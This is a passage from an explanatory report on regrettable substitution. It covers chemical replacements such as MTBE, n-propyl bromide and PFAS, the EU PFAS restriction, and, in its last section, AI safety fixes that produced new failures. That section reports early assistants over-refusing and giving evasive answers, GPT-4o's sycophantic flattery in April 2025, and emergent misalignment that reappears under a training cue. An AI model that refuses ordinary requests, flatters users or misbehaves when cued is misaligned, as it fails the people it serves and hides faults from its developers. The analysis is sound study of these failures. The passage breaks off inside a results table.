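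The other is to keep several technologies in use. If one turns out to be harmful, it does less damage because only part of the market depends on it. The European Environment Agency added in its 2013 report that people can drop a dangerous option more easily if others are already in use. It argued that the near-monopolies of leaded petrol, asbestos, CFCs and PCBs (oily chlorinated liquids once common in electrical equipment) made their harms last longer and spread further.

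### A worked example

An invented example shows how much these arguments depend on the available options. A government wants to replace a hazard that causes 100 units of harm a year. Substitute A is well understood and causes 10 units a year. Substitute B is new and untested, with a 90 per cent chance of causing only 2 units a year and a 10 per cent chance of causing 300. A one-year test, at an expense equivalent to 5 units of harm, would show which is true. If B fails, the government will use A.

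| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old hazard | 10 × 100 | 1,000 |
| Use A throughout | 10 × 10 | 100 |
| Use B untested and never withdraw it | 10 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 300) | 318 |
| Keep the old hazard while testing B | 100 + 5 + 9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10) | 130.2 |
| Use A while testing B | 10 + 5 + 9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10) | 40.2 |
| Use B untested; replace a bad B with A after two years; harm ends with use | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (2 × 300 + 8 × 10) | 86 |
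| The same, but the harm persists | 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (10 × 300 + 8 × 10) | 326 |

B will probably turn out to be the better product, but using it untested for ten years has an expected cost of 318, more than three times that of A. The small chance of a disaster accounts for 300 of this. Using B untested would be worth the risk only if the chance of its being harmful were below about 2.7 per cent.

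The test itself costs little, but keeping the old hazard in use during a year of testing costs 90 more than using A. If the old hazard stays in use throughout and the test takes longer than about eight months, the government would do better to adopt A and drop B. If A is in use during the test, the test could take nine years and still be worth doing.

Without A, the case for testing first is much weaker. If the government had to go back to the old hazard when B failed, testing B first would cost 211.2. Adopting B at once and withdrawing it after two years if it proved harmful would cost 158, provided the harm stopped when use did. Graham, Wiener and Sunstein are right to worry about this situation, in which caution about the substitute prolongs a known harm.

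Monitoring can also reduce the expected cost. Withdrawing a bad B after two years cuts it from 318 to 86, slightly less than using A throughout. Each extra year before withdrawal adds 29, so after about two and a half years B is no longer the better choice. Real withdrawals have taken far longer. Refiners kept using MTBE for about 26 years after it first appeared in American leaks, and the European Union banned Irgarol 24 years after Readman and colleagues reported it on the Riviera.

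If the harm persists, withdrawing B in this example raises the cost to 326, more than if B had stayed in use, because the government pays for A on top of damage that continues anyway. This result is exaggerated, because a persistent chemical usually builds up as people go on releasing it, so stopping still prevents further damage. Even so, a test done beforehand can prevent harm from a persistent chemical that monitoring can only limit.

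The 2013 report makes a related argument about false alarms. If a government restricts something that turns out to be harmless, it can lift the restriction, having lost only some time and money. If it waits and the danger is real, the damage may be permanent. This is a good argument for acting early against a persistent pollutant, but it applies equally to the substitute, since a hasty switch to a persistent replacement could also do permanent damage. Delaying the switch can do permanent damage too, for instance to children who breathe lead for another year.

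The example also tests the advice about diversity. Suppose a third substitute, C, has the same odds as B but is independent of it, and B and C each take half the market untested. The expected cost is still 318. The chance that the whole market is using a harmful product falls from 10 to 1 per cent, but the chance that at least part of it is rises from 10 to 19 per cent. Diversity therefore makes harm more likely but usually limits it to half the market. It lowers the expected cost only if people notice a problem and switch to the other product, so it works best with monitoring.

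### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the test never makes a mistake. If it missed half of the harmful substitutes, using A while testing B would cost 170.7 instead of 40.2, and the government would do better to stay with A. Testing B is worthwhile only if the test misses less than about 23 per cent of them. In practice, the main danger is testing for the wrong thing. The EPA's 1988 agreement with the oil companies produced plenty of data on inhaling MTBE but none on how long it lasts in groundwater.

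The example also assumes that someone knows the odds. For a real new chemical, nobody can say whether the chance of serious harm is 10 per cent or 1 per cent, and the worst outcome may be one that nobody has thought of. A familiar product like A can have unknown risks too. In 1960 most engineers would have said that the risks of CFCs, then a familiar product, were small and well understood.

Adding everything up in one unit also hides differences in the kind of harm and in who suffers it. Partly for these reasons, Late Lessons argues that there is "no credible way" to reduce the pros and cons of different options to a single figure. Two substitutes might each cause 10 units of harm a year, one by mildly irritating a million people's eyes and the other by crippling a few mechanics. Most people would not consider these equivalent.

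The example stops after ten years, too. TFA may last for centuries, so most of any harm it does would fall outside the calculation.

These are reasons not to take the totals literally. The example is more useful for finding which assumptions matter, and the most important is whether a tolerable stopgap exists.

### How often substitutes fail

One objection to the seventh lesson is that the Late Lessons reports mostly cover cases that went wrong and give no failure rate for substitutes. If failures are rare, testing every replacement before use might do more harm through delay than it prevents.

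To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need a list of restricted substances chosen without regard to outcome, and would have to trace what replaced each one. Successes would still be hard to count, because good substitutes such as the linear detergents attract little attention once adopted, and some apparent successes are chemicals that nobody has studied.

The seventh lesson doesn't always require a precise rate, however. In the worked example, the government has three choices: use A throughout, use B permanently without testing it, or use A while testing B. The third is best whenever the chance that B is harmful lies between about 0.45 and 93 per cent, so the government can misjudge that chance badly and still choose correctly.

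The rate matters much more if there is no A. In that case, keeping the old hazard while B is tested is better than adopting B permanently without testing only if the chance of harm is above about 5 per cent. The objection is therefore serious when the original is doing a lot of damage and there is only one replacement, but weaker when a reasonable stopgap is available, as water-based cleaners were for brake cleaning.

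### False alarms

The first Late Lessons report contained no cases in which governments had acted against a danger that proved not to exist. Its editors had invited industry representatives to suggest some, but say they received no suitable examples. For the second report, Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 alleged cases.

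To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions: regulators had acted on the suspected risk, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk was not real. These are the totals from their list:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
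| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Risk trade-off | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with cases in which governments failed to act. The 2013 report's conclusion goes further and says that more false alarms would be well worth accepting to avoid harm.

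The study shows that critics of regulation often cite bad examples of false alarms, including acid rain and the ozone hole. But 4 out of 88 doesn't measure how often regulators raise false alarms, because the 88 cases came from people looking for false alarms, and most came from a few books. Of the 32 cases clearly judged real or false, one in eight was false. Another 32 are unsettled, and some may turn out to have been harmless. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

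Hansen and Tickner probably also undercount trade-offs, because they give each case only one label. They classify "DDT and malaria" as a real risk, although critics cite it because restricting the insecticide may have let malaria return. Graham has argued that stopping the construction of nuclear plants left the United States deeply dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that nuclear power was expensive, could have serious accidents and produced dangerous waste. These points are relevant but don't show that burning more fossil fuel was safer.

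Swine flu is the clearest example on the list of precaution doing harm. In January 1976 a new strain infected twelve soldiers at an American army base, one of whom died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the expected epidemic never came. Doctors reported Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, in about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The government stopped the programme, which had cost over 100 million dollars, and later paid 83 million in compensation.

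A member of the expert committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until a pandemic looked more likely. The minutes record no real discussion of this. During a break, a few members apparently rejected the idea because it would take too long to distribute the vaccine. They had some reason to worry, since people had received only about a quarter of the available doses when the 1957 epidemic arrived. Stockpiling might have been the wrong choice if the flu had returned, but the committee should have compared it properly with the other options. Sunstein could cite the episode as evidence that precautions are risky, and the Late Lessons editors as evidence for comparing options.

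### Substitute risks as a reason not to ban

Companies can exploit the idea of risk trade-offs, because if every replacement might be dangerous, a manufacturer can always argue for keeping the original. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to the precautionary principle to vested interests worried about short-term costs, and some to scientists who want very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. But a self-interested argument can be correct, and some warnings about substitutes have turned out to be right.

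Nitrites are a good example. They give bacon and ham their colour and stop the growth of the bacterium that causes botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can react in the body to form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. US regulators decided against a ban because no single alternative could do everything nitrites did. In 1978 they instead required producers to use less nitrite in bacon and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the formation of nitrosamines. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of nitrosamines.

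Hansen and Tickner consider this sensible management of both risks, and that seems right. The regulators responded to the danger of botulism by looking for another way to reduce nitrosamines in bacon, rather than by doing nothing. Washington State's decision to postpone its ban on copper boat paint has a similar justification, though it has done less to solve the original problem.

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a US appeals court overturned most of the EPA's 1989 ban on asbestos products. Among other reasons, the court found that the agency had not properly weighed the dangers of substitutes, despite evidence that brakes without asbestos might cause more road deaths, and had not shown that less burdensome rules would be inadequate. The EPA did not ban chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still imported into the United States, until 2024.

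The court's concern about substitutes was reasonable. According to the Late Lessons editors, the first replacements for asbestos were other fibrous minerals that shared some of its dangerous features, such as fibre size. But the risks from these minerals turned out to be "much lower", which made them a poor reason to keep selling asbestos, though they did justify choosing replacements carefully. For brakes, the EPA could have allowed more time for testing while banning products that had safer substitutes.

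A warning about a substitute is most useful when it compares the substitute's estimated risk with the original's and covers more than one replacement. It also helps if the warning comes from someone with no stake in the outcome. The 2013 report argues that independent analysts should weigh the costs and benefits, because interested parties tend to exaggerate the cost of reducing a hazard. Interested parties may also warn about the wrong thing, as when industry groups opposed California's brake-cleaner ban without mentioning hexane.

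## Comparing alternatives and restricting whole families, 2014 to 2026

The Late Lessons editors urged regulators to compare several ways of meeting a need before settling on one. For chemicals, this comparison is called an alternatives assessment, and specialists have been developing methods for it since the early 1990s. The U.S. National Research Council's *A Framework to Guide Selection of Chemical Alternatives* (2014) reviewed ten existing frameworks and tools and proposed its own. The European Union is now considering a blunter approach, restricting almost the whole PFAS family at once so that companies can't replace one member with another.

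### Which option is safer?

In a risk assessment, regulators ask whether a chemical is safe enough at the levels people are exposed to. In an alternatives assessment, they ask which option is safer. Suppose workers breathe one solvent at a tenth of its legal limit and another at half of its limit. Both pass a risk assessment, but if the limits are equally protective, an alternatives assessment favours the first. But the best of five bad options may still be too dangerous to use, and regulators can't tell that from a comparison alone.

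Comparing two products is often easier than finding a safe dose of either. A garage choosing between hexane spray and a water-based cleaner doesn't need to know exactly what dose of n-hexane damages nerves. The choice is harder when one option damages nerves and the other may cause cancer, because someone has to decide which harm is worse.

The National Research Council describes the goal as an "informed consideration of the advantages and disadvantages" of the alternatives. In its case studies, users with different priorities apply the same framework, so two competent assessors could reasonably choose different products.

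### The steps, applied to a degreasing solvent

Imagine a factory in 1994 that cleans metal parts in hot trichloroethylene vapour and wants to stop, because the solvent is a suspected carcinogen. Many real factories switched to n-propyl bromide, which later turned out to damage nerves. With the 2014 framework, the factory would have gone through roughly these steps:

1. **Define the function.** The factory needs parts clean enough for the next process, such as painting or plating. It should specify how clean that is, since some parts need much less cleaning than others.
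2. **List the options, including doing without.** It could put n-propyl bromide in the same machine, wash the parts in water and detergent, use a cutting oil that comes off more easily, or skip a cleaning stage. If nothing works, the framework calls for research into new options.
3. **Check physical properties.** These show whether a chemical burns and where it is likely to go. N-propyl bromide boils at 71 °C and trichloroethylene at 87 °C, so n-propyl bromide gets into the air more readily.
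4. **Compare the hazards** to people and wildlife.
5. **Compare exposure.** Hazard may be enough to decide between two solvents that workers would use in the same way and in similar amounts. A water-based cleaner works differently, so the factory has to consider splashes on the skin as well as vapour.
6. **Consider the whole life cycle.** Water-based cleaning puts oil and metal into waste water, and heating the water and drying the parts takes energy.
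7. **Check performance and cost.** Water can rust steel and get trapped in narrow holes, and the factory would probably need a new machine. The framework makes this step optional, but few factories could afford to skip it.
8. **Choose, then keep checking** for problems after the switch.

A factory that started at step 4 with a list of solvents would never consider changing the cutting oil.

### How missing data changes the ranking

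In 1994 toxicologists had barely studied n-propyl bromide. Doctors began reporting nerve damage in workers in the late 1990s, and the US government did not publish its cancer study in rats and mice until 2011. The factory would therefore have had data gaps to fill at step 4.

The table uses a simplified scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high) for two hazards, cancer and nerve damage. Trichloroethylene gets 3 for cancer and 2 for nerve damage, and a typical water-based cleaner gets 1 for each.

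| How the factory scores a blank | Trichloroethylene | N-propyl bromide | Water-based cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| As low hazard (1) | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| As average (2) | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| As high hazard (3) | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| No blanks, using later evidence | 5 | 6 | 2 |

If the factory treats missing data as a sign of low hazard, n-propyl bromide ties with the water-based cleaner, and the factory would probably choose it because it works in the existing machine. Scoring blanks as high hazard gives the right answer here, but it would also count against a harmless but untested new solvent. The water-based cleaner scores 2 in every row, so a factory that can use it doesn't need to resolve the uncertainty about n-propyl bromide.

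GreenScreen, a scoring method developed by the American group Clean Production Action, takes a middle course. It grades chemicals from Benchmark 1 (avoid) to Benchmark 4 (prefer). A chemical with too many gaps in its data can't get a high grade, and if too little is known it gets a U, for "unspecified". A known serious hazard can still put a chemical in Benchmark 1, no matter how many other tests are missing.

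The scoring rules contain value judgements even when the data are complete. In GreenScreen, a high cancer hazard is enough to put a chemical in the worst grade, but nerve damage alone is not. GreenScreen would therefore probably have ranked n-hexane as preferable to perchloroethylene for brake cleaning. That ranking of the two chemicals is defensible, but it is a poor guide for a mechanic using nine cans a day, which is why the exposure step matters.

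### Predicting harm from chemical structure

Toxicologists can fill some gaps without new experiments. They look for parts of a molecule that often cause a particular harm, fit statistical models to past test results, or assume that an untested chemical behaves like a similar tested one, which is called "read-across". The National Research Council treats computer modelling as a supplement to traditional toxicology data.

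These predictions are more accurate for some harms than for others. Models that predict whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria are among the best because they are based on thousands of test results. Good ones match laboratory results roughly 80 per cent of the time, though they do worse on unfamiliar kinds of molecule. Cancer and harm to unborn children are harder to predict because they can arise in many different ways.

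Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate chemicals are harmful, and a model correctly classifies 80 per cent of the harmful ones and 80 per cent of the harmless ones.

- It flags 80 of the harmful chemicals and misses 20.
- It clears 720 of the harmless chemicals and wrongly flags 180.
- About 3 per cent of the chemicals it clears are harmful (20 of 740), compared with 10 per cent of the original list.
- Only 31 per cent of those it flags are harmful (80 of 260).

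This is useful for deciding what to test first, but not for approving a substitute. In the earlier worked example, the government could use untested substitute B if this model predicted it was safe, and familiar substitute A otherwise. Even if the prediction were free, the expected cost over ten years would be 100.4, compared with 100 for using A throughout and 40.2 for using A during a one-year test of B.

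Prediction would probably have helped with MTBE, because its ether group and its branching both count as signs of slow breakdown in biodegradation models. The nerve damage caused by n-hexane is much harder to predict. N-hexane is a chain of six carbon atoms, and the similar chains pentane and heptane, with five and seven, are far less damaging to nerves. The body turns n-hexane into a compound with two oxygen atoms spaced so that it can attack nerve proteins. Anyone who assumed that n-hexane behaved like pentane would have underestimated its danger to nerves.

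### Functional substitution

Functional substitution means asking what service people need before asking which chemical should provide it. Till receipts are a good example. Many shops print on heat-sensitive paper, in which bisphenol A (BPA) reacts with a dye to make dark letters. There are at least three ways to describe what a replacement has to do:

| The need | Possible replacements |
|---|---|
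| A chemical that develops the dye | Bisphenol S or another developer |
| A printed receipt | A different kind of paper or printer |
| A record of the purchase | An electronic receipt, or none unless the customer asks |

The US EPA compared 19 chemicals that could replace BPA in receipt paper and found none that was clearly safer. The European Union's limit on BPA in receipts took effect in January 2020, and many paper makers switched to bisphenol S. In 2023 France stopped shops from printing most receipts automatically, although customers can still ask for one. The rule was largely about waste, but it also reduces contact with whatever developer the paper contains.

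People sometimes need a paper receipt, for example to return something, and an electronic one may mean giving the shop an email address. But if most customers don't want a receipt at all, not printing one is better than finding a slightly less harmful developer.

### Essential use

An essential-use test limits exemptions from a ban to the uses that matter most. Governments adopted one under the Montreal Protocol in 1992. To count as essential, a use of an ozone-depleting gas had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society. It also had to have no acceptable alternative that was technically and economically feasible.

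Asthma inhalers qualified for an exemption because many relied on CFCs to propel the medicine, and a sudden ban could have killed people. Manufacturers then developed versions that used HFCs. The United States approved the first one in 1996 but allowed sales of CFC inhalers containing the same drug, albuterol, until the end of 2008. The exemption therefore lasted about 12 years after the first alternative was approved, partly because the new inhalers were more expensive. Dry-powder inhalers need no propellant, though some patients can't breathe in hard enough to use them.

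A use can fail the test even if it has no substitute. Racing ski wax would probably fail even if nothing worked as well as PFAS, because society can manage with slower skis. The harder part is deciding what society needs, and toxicologists are no better qualified to judge that than anyone else.

### The EU proposal on all PFAS

The European Commission promised in 2020 to phase out PFAS except where their use is essential. In January 2023, the Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed a restriction under REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals. It covers the manufacture, sale and use of all PFAS except some that break down completely, according to *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS* (de la Flor Tejero, 2026). The countries assessed 14 sectors in detail, received more than 5,600 comments, and added eight more sectors in an updated report in June 2025.

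The 2023 version would have banned most uses after 18 months. Some uses without ready alternatives would have had a further 5 years, such as air conditioning in certain petrol and diesel cars, or 12 years, such as some protective clothing. Active ingredients in pesticides and medicines were exempt with no time limit. This leaves a large gap in controlling TFA, because pesticides are a major source of it.

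Two ECHA committees then evaluated the proposal. The Risk Assessment Committee (RAC) adopted its final opinion on 2 March 2026, and the Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) agreed a draft opinion eight days later. Both supported a broad restriction. Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* explains that RAC favoured a full ban on scientific grounds, while SEAC preferred a ban with exemptions for specific uses.

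SEAC's draft supported exemptions where the evidence showed that alternatives were unavailable and the costs and benefits justified them, according to Speciality Chemicals Magazine's *ECHA committees support PFAS restriction*. Under an essential-use test, a company would first have to show that society needed its product. Under SEAC's approach, a company making a trivial product could argue for an exemption because it had no substitute and a ban would eliminate jobs.

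According to Arnold & Porter's *ECHA committees advance broad PFAS restriction under REACH* (2026), the draft left open whether the restriction was proportionate in some sectors, because the evaluation had not gone far enough for SEAC to judge. SpecialChem's *ECHA supports EU-wide restriction on PFAS* (2026) reports that SEAC also could not tell whether the emission controls RAC wanted for exempted users were proportionate.

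SEAC adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026). Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados “químicos eternos”* (2026) reports that the committee still supported a ban with specific exemptions. The Commission is expected to draft the legal text in 2027. Member states will then consider it, and the European Parliament and the Council will scrutinise it, so the exemptions could still change.

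### The case for restricting the whole family

The main argument for restricting PFAS as a family is that companies would no longer be able to switch from one PFAS to another, as they did from PFOA to GenX. The European Court of Auditors found in *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)* (2026) that restricting a PFAS takes five years on average and often leads to regrettable substitution by another PFAS already on the market.

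The auditors put the number of PFAS at about 10,000, with more than 1,400 in production and use. Restricting 1,400 of them one after another, at five years each, would take 7,000 years, or 350 years with 20 procedures running at once. Regulators wouldn't need to restrict every one, but a purely case-by-case approach still looks far too slow.

A family-wide rule also reduces the advantage companies get from having no data. REACH is supposed to work on the principle of "no data, no market", but the auditors say this has largely remained theory for PFAS. Most PFAS have never been registered under the law. *EU failing to protect consumers from 'forever chemicals'* (Huppe, 2026) gives the example of PTFE, the non-stick coating on many pans. Under a family-wide rule, a company that wants to keep using a PFAS has to argue for an exemption, so it has a reason to produce evidence.

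### The case against

Members of the family differ greatly in toxicity. The European limit on daily intake of TFA is nearly 500,000 times the American limit for PFOA, which suggests that PFOA is far more toxic. The two agencies used different methods, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it is hard to argue that the two chemicals are equally toxic.

The argument for treating them together is that both are persistent, so contamination with either is hard to reverse. This is a good reason to restrict uses that release PFAS when there is a decent alternative, but a weaker reason to restrict a small, well-contained use in a medical device, where a worse replacement would leave patients worse off.

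Finished PTFE is a solid made of very large molecules that the body doesn't readily absorb, so a PTFE-coated frying pan is a much smaller worry than PFOA in drinking water. However, factories have used PFOA and then GenX to make such polymers, and have released some of both. A risk assessment of the pan alone would miss these releases, which is one reason the 2014 framework includes the life cycle.

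Exemptions can deal with some of these differences, but too many would undo the benefit of a family-wide rule. Environmental groups want few exemptions and strict time limits on them, according to EEB's *ECHA experts back EU-wide restriction of PFAS “forever chemicals”* (2026). Time limits are sensible where companies are close to an alternative. Where nobody knows how to replace a PFAS, an exemption with a fixed end date could expire before an alternative exists, so it would be better to review the exemption regularly and require research.

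A class-based restriction also does not screen replacements from outside the class. California's ban on three chlorinated solvents in car-care products, for example, left n-hexane on sale. Companies that give up PFAS will still need to compare the alternatives.

### Whether these methods lead to better choices

One of the better examples is Washington State's decision to postpone its ban on copper boat paint after reviewing the alternatives.

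California's furniture rules are another example. For decades the state required the foam inside furniture to resist a small open flame, and manufacturers usually complied by adding flame retardants. In 2013 it adopted a test based on smouldering cigarettes, a major cause of fatal furniture fires. Manufacturers can pass this test with suitable fabrics and barriers, and many stopped adding the chemicals. The state had focused on its goal of reducing fire deaths instead of looking for a better flame retardant. The new test gives less assurance against candles and lighters, so fire statistics matter as much as chemical measurements in judging the change.

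These cases show that a comparison can improve a decision, but not how often it does. To find out, researchers would need to compare replacements chosen with and without an alternatives assessment. The PFAS restriction can't provide evidence yet, because it isn't law.

An assessment can also come too late. In 2009, the main US suppliers of the flame retardant decaBDE agreed to stop selling it by the end of 2013. The EPA didn't publish its comparison of about 30 alternatives until January 2014, so many of the suppliers' customers had to choose a replacement before the comparison was ready.

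### Time and money

A company can search the existing literature on a few substitutes fairly cheaply, but running new tests to fill the gaps costs much more. A standard cancer study exposes rats and mice to a chemical for two years and can cost millions of dollars. That is a lot for a small paint maker, but not for an oil company about to add a chemical to a whole country's petrol. Governments could reduce the burden by having companies that need the same kind of substitute share the cost of testing.

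The better option sometimes saves money, as water-based cleaning did for repair shops. Savings cannot be assumed for PFAS, which have thousands of uses, some in machines that would be expensive to redesign. The European Court of Auditors did not examine the economic effects of restricting them. Huppe cites an estimate that PFAS exposure costs Europe 52 to 84 billion euros a year in healthcare, but a ban would not save all of that soon, because people would still be exposed to PFAS already in the environment.

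The formal process on the PFAS proposal took almost five and a half years, from the countries' notice of intent in July 2021 to SEAC's final opinion. The countries had already spent more than a year gathering evidence. The formal process took only slightly longer than the average for a single PFAS, which is quick for a proposal covering thousands. But nearly all of those chemicals stayed on sale in the meantime, and the auditors found that the EU had started no new PFAS restrictions since the proposal. Officials may have seen little point in restricting a few PFAS separately while a rule for all of them was being prepared.

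Restrictions still need to be enforced after they are adopted. A third of EU countries carried out no targeted checks on compliance with the existing PFAS restrictions between 2020 and 2025.

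## Safety fixes for AI systems that produced new failures, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a chatbot to avoid harmful answers, and early versions told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. The training was a safety fix, meaning a change to an AI system's training, data or deployment intended to remove a known failure. Like a replacement chemical, a safety fix can bring back the original harm, move it elsewhere or cause a different one. It can also hide the original failure from the developers' tests.

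Developers build a chatbot by training a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then adjusting how it answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps in this adjustment. The company first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores often come from a separate preference model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which one they would choose. It can score far more answers than people could read. Training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores well, which may not be quite what the developers wanted.

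### Refusals

Anthropic's original problem was that a model trained only to be helpful would also help with harmful requests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to fix this with two sets of comparisons. In one, workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the better of two answers. In the other, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful one, so that researchers could explore the model's weaknesses thoroughly.

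The resulting models were much harder to provoke into harmful replies than models trained only to be helpful. But early versions gave the same exaggerated reply, such as advice to see a therapist, to anything remotely sensitive. The researchers blame the data. To score well on a harmful request, a model only had to recognise it and reply with something like "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than being helpful. The workers had picked the worst answers, so the data contained little about what a good answer to a harmful request looks like.

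Using more prompts with ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem. The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness also had less effect on larger models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training preference models, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in a tiny model but only 1.5 per cent in one about 4,000 times larger.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that the earlier assistant still often refused to discuss controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could go on giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. The workers who compared its answers had rewarded this evasiveness, because a flat refusal is rarely the more harmful of two answers.

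The researchers' new method replaced human judgements of harm with a model's, though people still judged helpfulness. A model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against a written principle and revised it, and they trained on the revisions. A model then made 182,831 comparisons of pairs of answers for harmlessness, using one of 16 principles each time.

The new assistant was "virtually never evasive" and explained its objections instead. Workers rated it less harmful than the earlier assistant at the same level of helpfulness, but the test was biased in the new assistant's favour. The researchers had told the workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and the earlier assistant had learned from comparisons made without that instruction. New human comparisons with better instructions might also have removed much of the evasiveness.

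Assistants trained too long with Constitutional AI also became overly harsh in reply to harmful requests, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. They also capped the probability that the model comparing replies could give to the one it preferred, because a model that reasons before choosing tends to put that probability near 100%. They thought both changes helped, but they judged this by the quality of the replies and did not count how many were harsh.

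Refusal training can also fail by letting through dangerous requests that sound innocent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two requests for the same information about igniting a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model refused the more suspicious-sounding request and answered the other in full.

OpenAI's remedy, which it calls safe completions, judges the answer instead of the request. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for safety, and the reward is the two multiplied together. Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars. The scores below are invented:

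| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| An overview of common methods | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| The same overview with a few usable details | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A flat refusal now scores very low, which encourages the model to give a safe answer instead. But the last row shows that a slightly unsafe answer can outscore a perfectly safe one if it is helpful enough. Whether this happens depends largely on how severely the scorer penalizes small violations.

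Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained with refusals and the other with safe completions. People compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. The share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

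The gap was larger between the released models o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5, which was trained to give safe completions. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's. But GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, so the controlled comparison is better evidence about the method.

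OpenAI's automatic scores probably overstate the gain in helpfulness on malicious requests, because the scale gives a flat refusal the lowest mark by definition. The human ratings don't have this problem. In the controlled comparison, safe completions did slightly worse than refusals on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, plausibly because they say more. The researchers think these extra failures were mostly minor.

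Even the evasive assistant was probably better than no fix, since a useless answer usually does less harm than competent help with a crime. Safe completions seem better than either. Researchers are still trying to improve refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, aims to keep the refusal but add an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### The GPT-4o update

Training on people's approval can also reward flattery, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time.

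By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

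None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but people enjoy flattery, so the trial was poorly suited to catching it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The EPA's 1988 testing agreement on MTBE had a similar gap, because it left out groundwater.

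The update does not really count as a safety fix, because OpenAI wanted to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data, not to remove a particular known failure. The new feedback signal was partly corrective, since a thumbs-down usually marks a bad answer, but by that standard almost any improvement would be a safety fix. Withdrawing the update was more clearly a safety fix. It worked because OpenAI still had the older model and could restore it within about a day, whereas contaminated groundwater cannot be restored that way.

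### New failures and hidden old ones

A failure that appears after a fix may be new, or it may be the original failure in a situation nobody tested. To find out, developers can run the test that revealed it on a model without the fix. If that model fails at least as often, the fix left an old failure in place; if it passes, the fix probably created a new one.

A fix may still be worth keeping if it hides part of a failure and people know its limits, but one that creates a new failure has to be compared with doing nothing.

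Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden failures after three common fixes for emergent misalignment in *Conditional misalignment*. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

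The first fix was to mix the bad training data with harmless data. The second was to train on harmless data afterwards. The third was to change the prompts in the training data so that the bad behaviour seemed acceptable, for instance by saying that the insecure code was for a class on security. The researchers asked the models ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a cue that resembled the training data. For the first two fixes, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as Python code. For the third, it was a note that the answer was for a class.

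| Fix | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
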